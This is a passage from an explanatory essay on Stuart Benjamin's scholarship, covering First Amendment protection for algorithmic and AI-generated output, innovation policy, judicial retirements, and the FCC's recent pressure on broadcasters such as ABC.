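In the same article, Benjamin predicted that the Supreme Court would find two 2021 state laws unconstitutional in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a challenge brought by an industry group. Florida's law barred large social media platforms from banning political candidates, and Texas's law barred them from discriminating by viewpoint. In 2024 the Court instead sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined the laws' full scope.

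The majority did agree with him about editing. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the First Amendment protects those who compile and curate other people's speech when the government orders them to include messages they would rather leave out. This protection applies even if a platform excludes only a few posts. She added that a state may not interfere with private speech to achieve its own idea of ideological balance.

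Justice Samuel Alito called most of this "nonbinding dicta", meaning remarks unnecessary to the decision, according to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC (2024)*. He had a point, since the Court did not rule on whether either law was valid. But lower courts are unlikely to ignore the passage, because a majority wrote it to guide them and the Court quoted *Moody* on editorial discretion in the TikTok case six months later.

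Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote that how platforms use AI "might have constitutional significance". She suggested that First Amendment coverage may depend on whether a human being made an expressive choice. Benjamin's 2021 chapter sets a similar condition.

Benjamin (2026), in *Content Moderation and the First Amendment*, a Volokh Conspiracy post of 6 May, wrote that the Court in *Moody* had "squarely" stated what he argued in 2013 about algorithmic editing. The word "stated" is accurate whether or not the passage is binding. But he favoured caution about extending First Amendment coverage to messages that AI sends without meaningful human involvement. The post shares its title with his chapter in an Oxford University Press volume on platform regulation in the United States and Europe.

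Benjamin's caution is consistent with what he wrote in 2013, but it leaves open how much involvement is enough to count as speech. A company that trains a chatbot makes many choices about how it should answer, but nobody there chooses the particular sentences a user reads.

In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that the First Amendment covers those sentences anyway. One of his reasons, which resembles Benjamin's, is that AI companies make editorial choices when they select training data and limit what a model will output. He thinks the stronger reason is the public's right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it held that a city could not hold a bookseller responsible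 for the contents of every book in his shop, because he would stock fewer books and the public would have less to read. Barthold reasons that pressure on AI companies would restrict readers in the same way.

This is a good answer to the Tolstoy Bot problem. The cases establish that readers have rights of their own, but they do not show that those rights extend to text without a human author, because people had written the propaganda and the books.

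In *Speech Certainty* (2025), Austin and Levy take the opposite position, arguing that people speak only when they know what they are saying at the moment they say it. A programmer who writes every rule by hand can know what the program will do. A machine learning system works out its own rules from examples and makes predictions that are sometimes wrong, so a platform that uses one to remove hate speech will inevitably publish some. Austin and Levy conclude that the output of such systems is not the programmer's speech and gets no First Amendment protection.

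Austin and Levy's principle would exclude much of what Benjamin counts as speech, including most modern search results and social media feeds. It is also hard to reconcile with *Turner*, because a cable operator does not know what its channels will broadcast tomorrow. Austin and Levy could reply that the operator at least knows which channels it picked. But a platform also knows which policy it told its software to apply, and Benjamin would say that the policy is the human decision that matters.

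The courts have not chosen among these views. The Regulatory Review's *A New Approach to Understanding Content Moderation* (2025) reports that lower courts were still struggling with platform laws more than a year after *Moody*, and Reid (2026), in *Moody v. Netchoice and Telecom Law's First Amendment*, finds that the decision raised more questions than it answered. A federal district court in Florida issued one of the first rulings on chatbots in 2025. A mother had sued Character.AI after her teenage son died by suicide following conversations with one of its chatbots. The judge refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, writing that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The ruling did not decide that chatbot output can never be speech, and the case later settled.

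## What has he argued about the power of agencies and courts?

Benjamin has also written about how agencies and courts reach decisions and what constrains them. Some of this work, all of it co-authored, has little to do with communications law. In his latest long article, he returns to the FCC and argues that the law does little to stop a president from using the agency against broadcasters.

### A White House office for innovation

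Benjamin and Arti Rai, a patent scholar at Duke, argued in *Fixing Innovation Policy* (2008) that nobody in the US government looked at innovation as a whole. *Structuring U.S. Innovation Policy* (2009), a shorter version they wrote for a Washington think tank, explains the neglect partly by incentives. Officials rarely stay long enough to take credit for long-term results, and established companies lobby better than the start-ups most likely to produce breakthroughs. Courts can't make up for this, because they consider only the dispute in front of them, after the fact.

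Agencies also worked against one another. The FCC wanted Internet telephone companies to compete with the old telephone companies, but the patent office had granted Verizon, Sprint and AT&T broad patents on parts of the technology. All three sued Vonage, a much smaller Internet telephone company, which paid large sums to settle. Benjamin and Rai thought the patent office had almost certainly not meant to take sides.

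The White House already had an office that reviewed the costs and benefits of major regulations. Benjamin and Rai thought its staff were poorly equipped to judge long-term effects on technology. The office also reviewed only general rules, while many decisions that matter to inventors, such as patent grants, are made case by case.

They proposed a separate Office of Innovation Policy, which the president could create by executive order. It would supply the innovation part of the existing cost-benefit reviews, suggest new actions to agencies and comment on their plans. An agency would have to answer those comments in public, and a court could send back a decision if the agency had ignored them. Courts already do this in "hard look" review, in which they check that an agency considered the main arguments and data against its position.

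The office could also return a decision to the agency, but only once, and it would have no veto. Benjamin and Rai did not want innovation to override goals such as health and safety. They also expected lobbyists to take less interest in an office that could not block decisions.

To see what persuades an agency, they read the public comments in three FCC proceedings, on media ownership, broadband over power lines and unused television frequencies. Citizens mostly sent form letters, and nearly all the comments repeated points others had already made. But the FCC listened to expert submissions from another government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. This supports the proposal only modestly, because the evidence comes from one agency and three unusually prominent proceedings.

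They had better evidence against leaving the job to the agencies. An executive order already required agencies to analyse how their rules affected the balance between federal and state power, but researchers had found such an analysis in less than 1 per cent of rulemakings. They addressed the proposal to President Obama, who did not create the office.

### Anti-patents

Benjamin's other proposal on innovation concerns inventions that companies have a reason to hide. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the company took reasonable precautions, which depends partly on what precautions exist. A manufacturer that invents a safer design may therefore raise the standard that courts apply to its own products. Jotwell reports allegations that, for this reason, Blitz did not add flame arrestors to its petrol cans and Bic withheld childproof designs for its lighters.

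Baharad, Benjamin and Guttel (2024), in *Anti-Patents*, propose giving the inventor of a safer design an "anti-patent" on top of an ordinary patent. The rest of the industry would have to meet the new standard of care, but the inventor would be immune from it. To avoid liability, competitors would have to pay the inventor to use the safer design. Baharad and colleagues argue that this would work better than prizes, grants or tax breaks.

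The drawback is that people injured by the inventor's own products could not rely on the new standard when they sued. They lose little if the company would otherwise have kept the invention secret, because the standard would never have risen. But if the company would have released it anyway, they lose a claim they would have had. A court or patent office would struggle to tell the two situations apart.

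### When justices retire

Benjamin has also studied how lower courts treat Supreme Court decisions. The Court insists that its precedents bind those courts until it overrules them, even if its membership changes. But in *Judicial Retirements and the Staying Power of U.S. Supreme Court Decisions* (2016), Benjamin and Georg Vanberg, a political scientist at Duke, found that appeals judges take into account which justices have left the Court.

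Their explanation is that appeals judges dislike being reversed, so they look for signs of what the current Supreme Court thinks. Ideological change is one sign, but it is hard to measure. Retirements are easy to notice, and they bring in justices who never joined the old opinion.

To test this, Benjamin and Vanberg used Shepard's Citations, a research service whose lawyers read every published opinion and classify how it treats earlier cases. For each year from 1953 to 2012, they counted how often the federal appeals courts followed each Supreme Court majority opinion, and how often those courts criticised, questioned or limited it. The data covered 5,813 opinions and 188,424 "opinion-years" (one opinion in one year).

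They then used a negative binomial model, a standard method for analyzing counts of uncommon events that tend to cluster, to estimate how these counts changed as members of the original majority left. The controls included the opinion's age, the size of the majority and the Court's ideological movement.

Once the whole majority had gone, the predicted number of hostile treatments was about nine times higher for unanimous decisions, four times higher for 7–2 decisions and three times higher for 5–4 decisions. These are multiples of a very small number, since 83 per cent of the opinions never received a hostile treatment. Judges who dislike a precedent more often just avoid following it. The working paper reports that the predicted number of times courts followed an opinion fell by roughly 70 per cent for unanimous decisions and 100 per cent for 5–4 decisions.

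Those last two figures look too high. A model of this kind never predicts exactly zero, and the coefficient in the paper's table implies falls of about 47 and 30 per cent, other things equal. Retirements and age also rise together, so a single control for age may not fully separate their effects. The direction of the effect is well supported, because a second type of model gave the same result, but its size is less certain.

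By this measure, *Red Lion* and *Pacifica*, the two cases that let the government regulate broadcasters more than other media, should be weak precedents. The last justice from either majority, John Paul Stevens, retired in 2010. Benjamin thinks the current Court would probably overrule both if someone brought it the right case. For decades nobody did, because the FCC made little use of the power those cases gave it.

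### How the FCC can press broadcasters

In *Making Broadcast Content Regulation Aggressive Again*, Benjamin (2026) describes how that restraint began under President Reagan and ended in President Trump's second term. The FCC repealed the fairness doctrine in the 1980s and stopped enforcing most of its other content rules, apart from bursts of indecency enforcement in 1987 and the early 2000s. No Democratic president brought the rules back, though many commentators expected one to.

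The FCC still had power over broadcasters. Most broadcast licences last eight years, and every renewal or transfer must meet the public interest standard, so a company that owns stations usually needs the agency's approval for a merger. The FCC and the courts have long read the standard to cover much more than competition.

Administrative law does little to narrow this discretion. Benjamin argues that a new administration can revive old content policies and invent new ones. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), a case about isolated swear words on television, the Supreme Court made such reversals easier by holding that an agency need not prove its new policy better than its old one. The First Amendment would normally limit such policies, but *Red Lion* and *Pacifica* weaken its protection for broadcasters.

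The FCC's independence from the White House remained. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court had allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause. FCC commissioners long had similar protection, though only by implication, according to an essay in Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog. Benjamin's article predicted that the Court would probably overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. The Court did so by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A commissioner who defies the president on a broadcaster's licence now has good reason to expect dismissal.

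Benjamin once wanted more White House influence over agencies like the FCC. In 2009 he and Rai argued that the innovation office they proposed could lawfully send decisions back even to independent agencies. The proposal is more consistent with his present view than it first appears, because the office would have acted in public and could only have delayed a decision.

He also notes that, except on indecency, support for a broad public interest standard has come mostly from the left and opposition mostly from the right. In the introduction, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law* excerpts, he asks whether Trump's second term will lead the two sides to switch positions.

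### Kimmel and the war in the Gulf

Brendan Carr, whom Trump made FCC chairman in January 2025, has often invoked the agency's policy against news distortion. In September 2025 the comedian Jimmy Kimmel made remarks in his ABC monologue after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr threatened the licences of stations that carried the show, and ABC took it off the air for several days. Benjamin criticized Carr's response in a post that year titled *The FCC Chair's Unprecedented, and Constitutionally Problematic, Response to Jimmy Kimmel*.

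Benjamin explained the FCC's news distortion policy in Duke Law's *Why the FCC is reviving the news distortion rule* (2025). The policy applies only to news programmes. The FCC must show that a station's owners or managers deliberately misrepresented a significant event, and it needs outside evidence such as written instructions, unused footage or proof of a bribe. Since 1982 the FCC had found only one violation, in which a news programme attached incendiary devices to a truck for a report on its "unsafe" fuel tank. The penalty was a letter of admonishment that did not affect the station's licence renewal. Benjamin said that treating Kimmel's comedy show as news would be a first for the agency.

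In March 2026 Carr used the same policy to threaten broadcasters over their coverage of the war with Iran. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported, citing US officials, that an Iranian missile damaged five American refuelling planes at a base in Saudi Arabia. Trump replied that four of the five had almost no damage. Within three hours Carr reposted this and told broadcasters that were "running hoaxes and news distortions" to "correct course before their license renewals come up".

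Benjamin answered in *Brendan Carr and the Fog of War*, on The Volokh Conspiracy. He wrote that the two accounts differed little. Nobody can be sure of every fact in a war, he argued, so a rule against mistakes would leave very little war reporting. He also doubted that the Supreme Court's broadcasting cases would help Carr. *Red Lion* was about adding speech that the government considers valuable, and *Pacifica* was about indecency. Neither clearly gives the government more power over false statements on television than over false statements in print.

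Trump had attacked a newspaper, but Carr directed the complaint at broadcasters, which, unlike newspapers, the FCC can regulate.

### Equal time for candidates

Carr has a firmer legal basis for the equal time rule, because Congress wrote it into the statute. A station that lets one candidate appear must offer the same opportunity to that candidate's opponents, except on news programmes and in coverage of news events. On a Hoover Institution podcast in early 2026, Benjamin described how the FCC began stretching the news exception in 1984. The exception covered Phil Donahue's talk show first, then Jerry Springer, Jay Leno's *Tonight Show* and finally, in 2003, Howard Stern. The agency could not repeal the statute, so it interpreted the rule in a way that left it with almost no effect.

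Carr has moved to narrow the exception again. In February 2026 the ABC talk show *The View* interviewed James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, and the FCC began to investigate. The Washington Examiner's *ABC takes FCC to task over equal airtime dispute involving The View* reports that Stephen Colbert's interview with Talarico went to YouTube instead of CBS. Talarico had two opponents in the primary, so Colbert would have had to give the race three times as much airtime. Benjamin pointed out that a station breaks the rule only if it refuses a candidate who asks for time. He thought Carr was inviting such requests.

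Eugene Volokh, the podcast's co-host and also a critic of special rules for broadcasters, offered what he considered the best argument for the rule. Because the government forbids almost everyone to broadcast, he argued, it can reasonably ask the few who get that privilege to treat rival candidates alike. Benjamin replied with a variation on his printing-press example. If the government licensed all the steel used to make presses, he had no doubt that the Court would stop it from using those licences to control newspapers.

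His second, practical reply was that candidates depend less on broadcasters than they once did. In the 1970s the three big networks had more than 90 per cent of the television audience, so a candidate they ignored was in serious trouble. Broadcast stations now have about 20 per cent. This reply is stronger than the steel example because it directly addresses Volokh's concern about fairness in elections. The steel example mainly restates Benjamin's old complaint that the government should not have taken control of spectrum.

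### The case for the FCC's approach

Carr argues that he is enforcing conditions that broadcasters accepted. He has said that licences "are not sacred cows" and that companies must serve the public interest or face consequences. Daniel Suhr develops the argument in *In Defense of the FCC's Goal of Viewpoint Diversity*. He runs the Center for American Rights, a law firm that has filed several of the complaints now before the FCC.

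Suhr points out that Carr sounds much like Newton Minow, President Kennedy's FCC chairman, who told broadcasters that there was "nothing permanent or sacred" about a licence. He also cites a precedent from 1975, when the FCC took away the licences of Star Stations, whose owner had ordered his news director to run only favourable stories about one Senate candidate and unfavourable ones about the opponent. Suhr thinks network television now routinely does the same for the Democrats. He writes that 97 per cent of Kimmel's jokes target conservatives. He sees pressure on the networks as a way to get more viewpoints on the air.

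Star Stations supports Benjamin's side at least as much as Suhr's. In that case, the FCC had evidence of an owner's instruction to slant the news. The distortion policy requires that kind of evidence, and Suhr offers none for Kimmel. His material on viewpoint diversity comes largely from the FCC's ownership rules, which are meant to spread stations among more owners without judging what each one says.

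Suhr's argument is stronger when he notes that broadcasters want late-night shows to count as news under one rule but not another. The FCC treated Leno's show as news when Arnold Schwarzenegger appeared on it as a candidate, which spared the network from giving his rivals time. Suhr asks why late-night shows shouldn't also count as news under the FCC's policy on distortion. One answer is that an interview with a candidate can be news even when the jokes before it are not. But the FCC's generous reading of the news exception did make Suhr's argument possible.

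*Red Lion* also supports Suhr to some extent, because it upheld a duty to present opposing views. The FCC could try to restore that duty openly, for every station, and defend it in court. Carr has instead targeted particular programmes, which makes it much easier to suspect that he objects to their politics.

### Remedies, and the suit by ABC

Benjamin considers several ways to limit the FCC's power. The Supreme Court could overrule *Red Lion* and *Pacifica*, or Congress could repeal the public interest standard. Broadcasters and others could sue over jawboning, informal government pressure on private speakers. In 2024 the Supreme Court let the National Rifle Association pursue such a claim against a New York official who had allegedly pressed insurers to cut ties with the group.

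He thinks limits on standing and the "misaligned incentives" of intermediaries cause problems for these suits, according to the abstract in Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room*. To have standing, a speaker must show that the government caused the harm. The Court dismissed another 2024 case because social media users could not prove that officials' pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had led to the removal of their posts. The company under pressure could sue more easily, but it may not want to, and a network that needs approval for a merger might drop a comedian rather than sue.

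ABC and its parent, Disney, did sue the FCC in August, calling its early review of ABC's licences retaliation for protected speech. The FCC had ordered ABC to apply by 28 May 2026 to renew the licences of its eight stations. They were not due to expire until between December 2028 and August 2031, so the reviews came from two and a half to more than five years early (ABC, 2026). Carr said the review was about the company's diversity policies and not Kimmel's jokes. WHYY's *Disney sues FCC over challenge to broadcast licenses* reports that he also cited broadcasters' duty to operate in the public interest. ABC and Disney told the court that "total capitulation" was their only other way to end the threat (Fortune, 2026).

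A week later Benjamin discussed the case on another podcast, the Hoover Institution's *The Process Is The Punishment* (2026). As the title suggests, the cost of an investigation alone can frighten a broadcaster, even if the FCC never takes away its licence. The conversation also covered pretext and whether the case might lead the Supreme Court to reconsider its treatment of broadcasters.

On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan, a federal trial judge in Washington, largely sided with ABC, refusing to dismiss the suit and temporarily blocking the early review (Lindsay, 2026, *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order*). She wrote, "This is not a close case" (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*), and found that ABC was likely to succeed on its First Amendment claim. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, urged other broadcasters to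 "choose courage over capitulation".

The ruling is preliminary, but it is the best evidence so far that a broadcaster can win. It may do little to get *Red Lion* overruled, because a court can punish retaliation without deciding how much regulation of broadcasting the First Amendment allows. ABC also had advantages that others lack. It could point to a formal order, and Disney could afford the lawyers.

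### Pressure without a threat

Benjamin's most pessimistic argument is that a president may not need the FCC at all to pressure companies. If a president attacks everyone who displeases him, companies learn that crossing him will hurt them, and they adjust before anyone threatens them. A jawboning suit requires a threat, and presidents are generally free to criticise whomever they like. Benjamin concludes that norms of self-restraint had been protecting broadcasters more than the law had.

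ABC's complaint contains an example that partly fits. When Trump gave a prime-time address on 16 July 2026, ABC made an editorial judgment not to show it live. Nobody had ordered the company to carry the speech, but it knew he wanted live coverage and says it considered the risk of retaliation. However, the FCC was already reviewing ABC's licences, so the example can't show how ABC would have behaved if it had feared only the president's anger.
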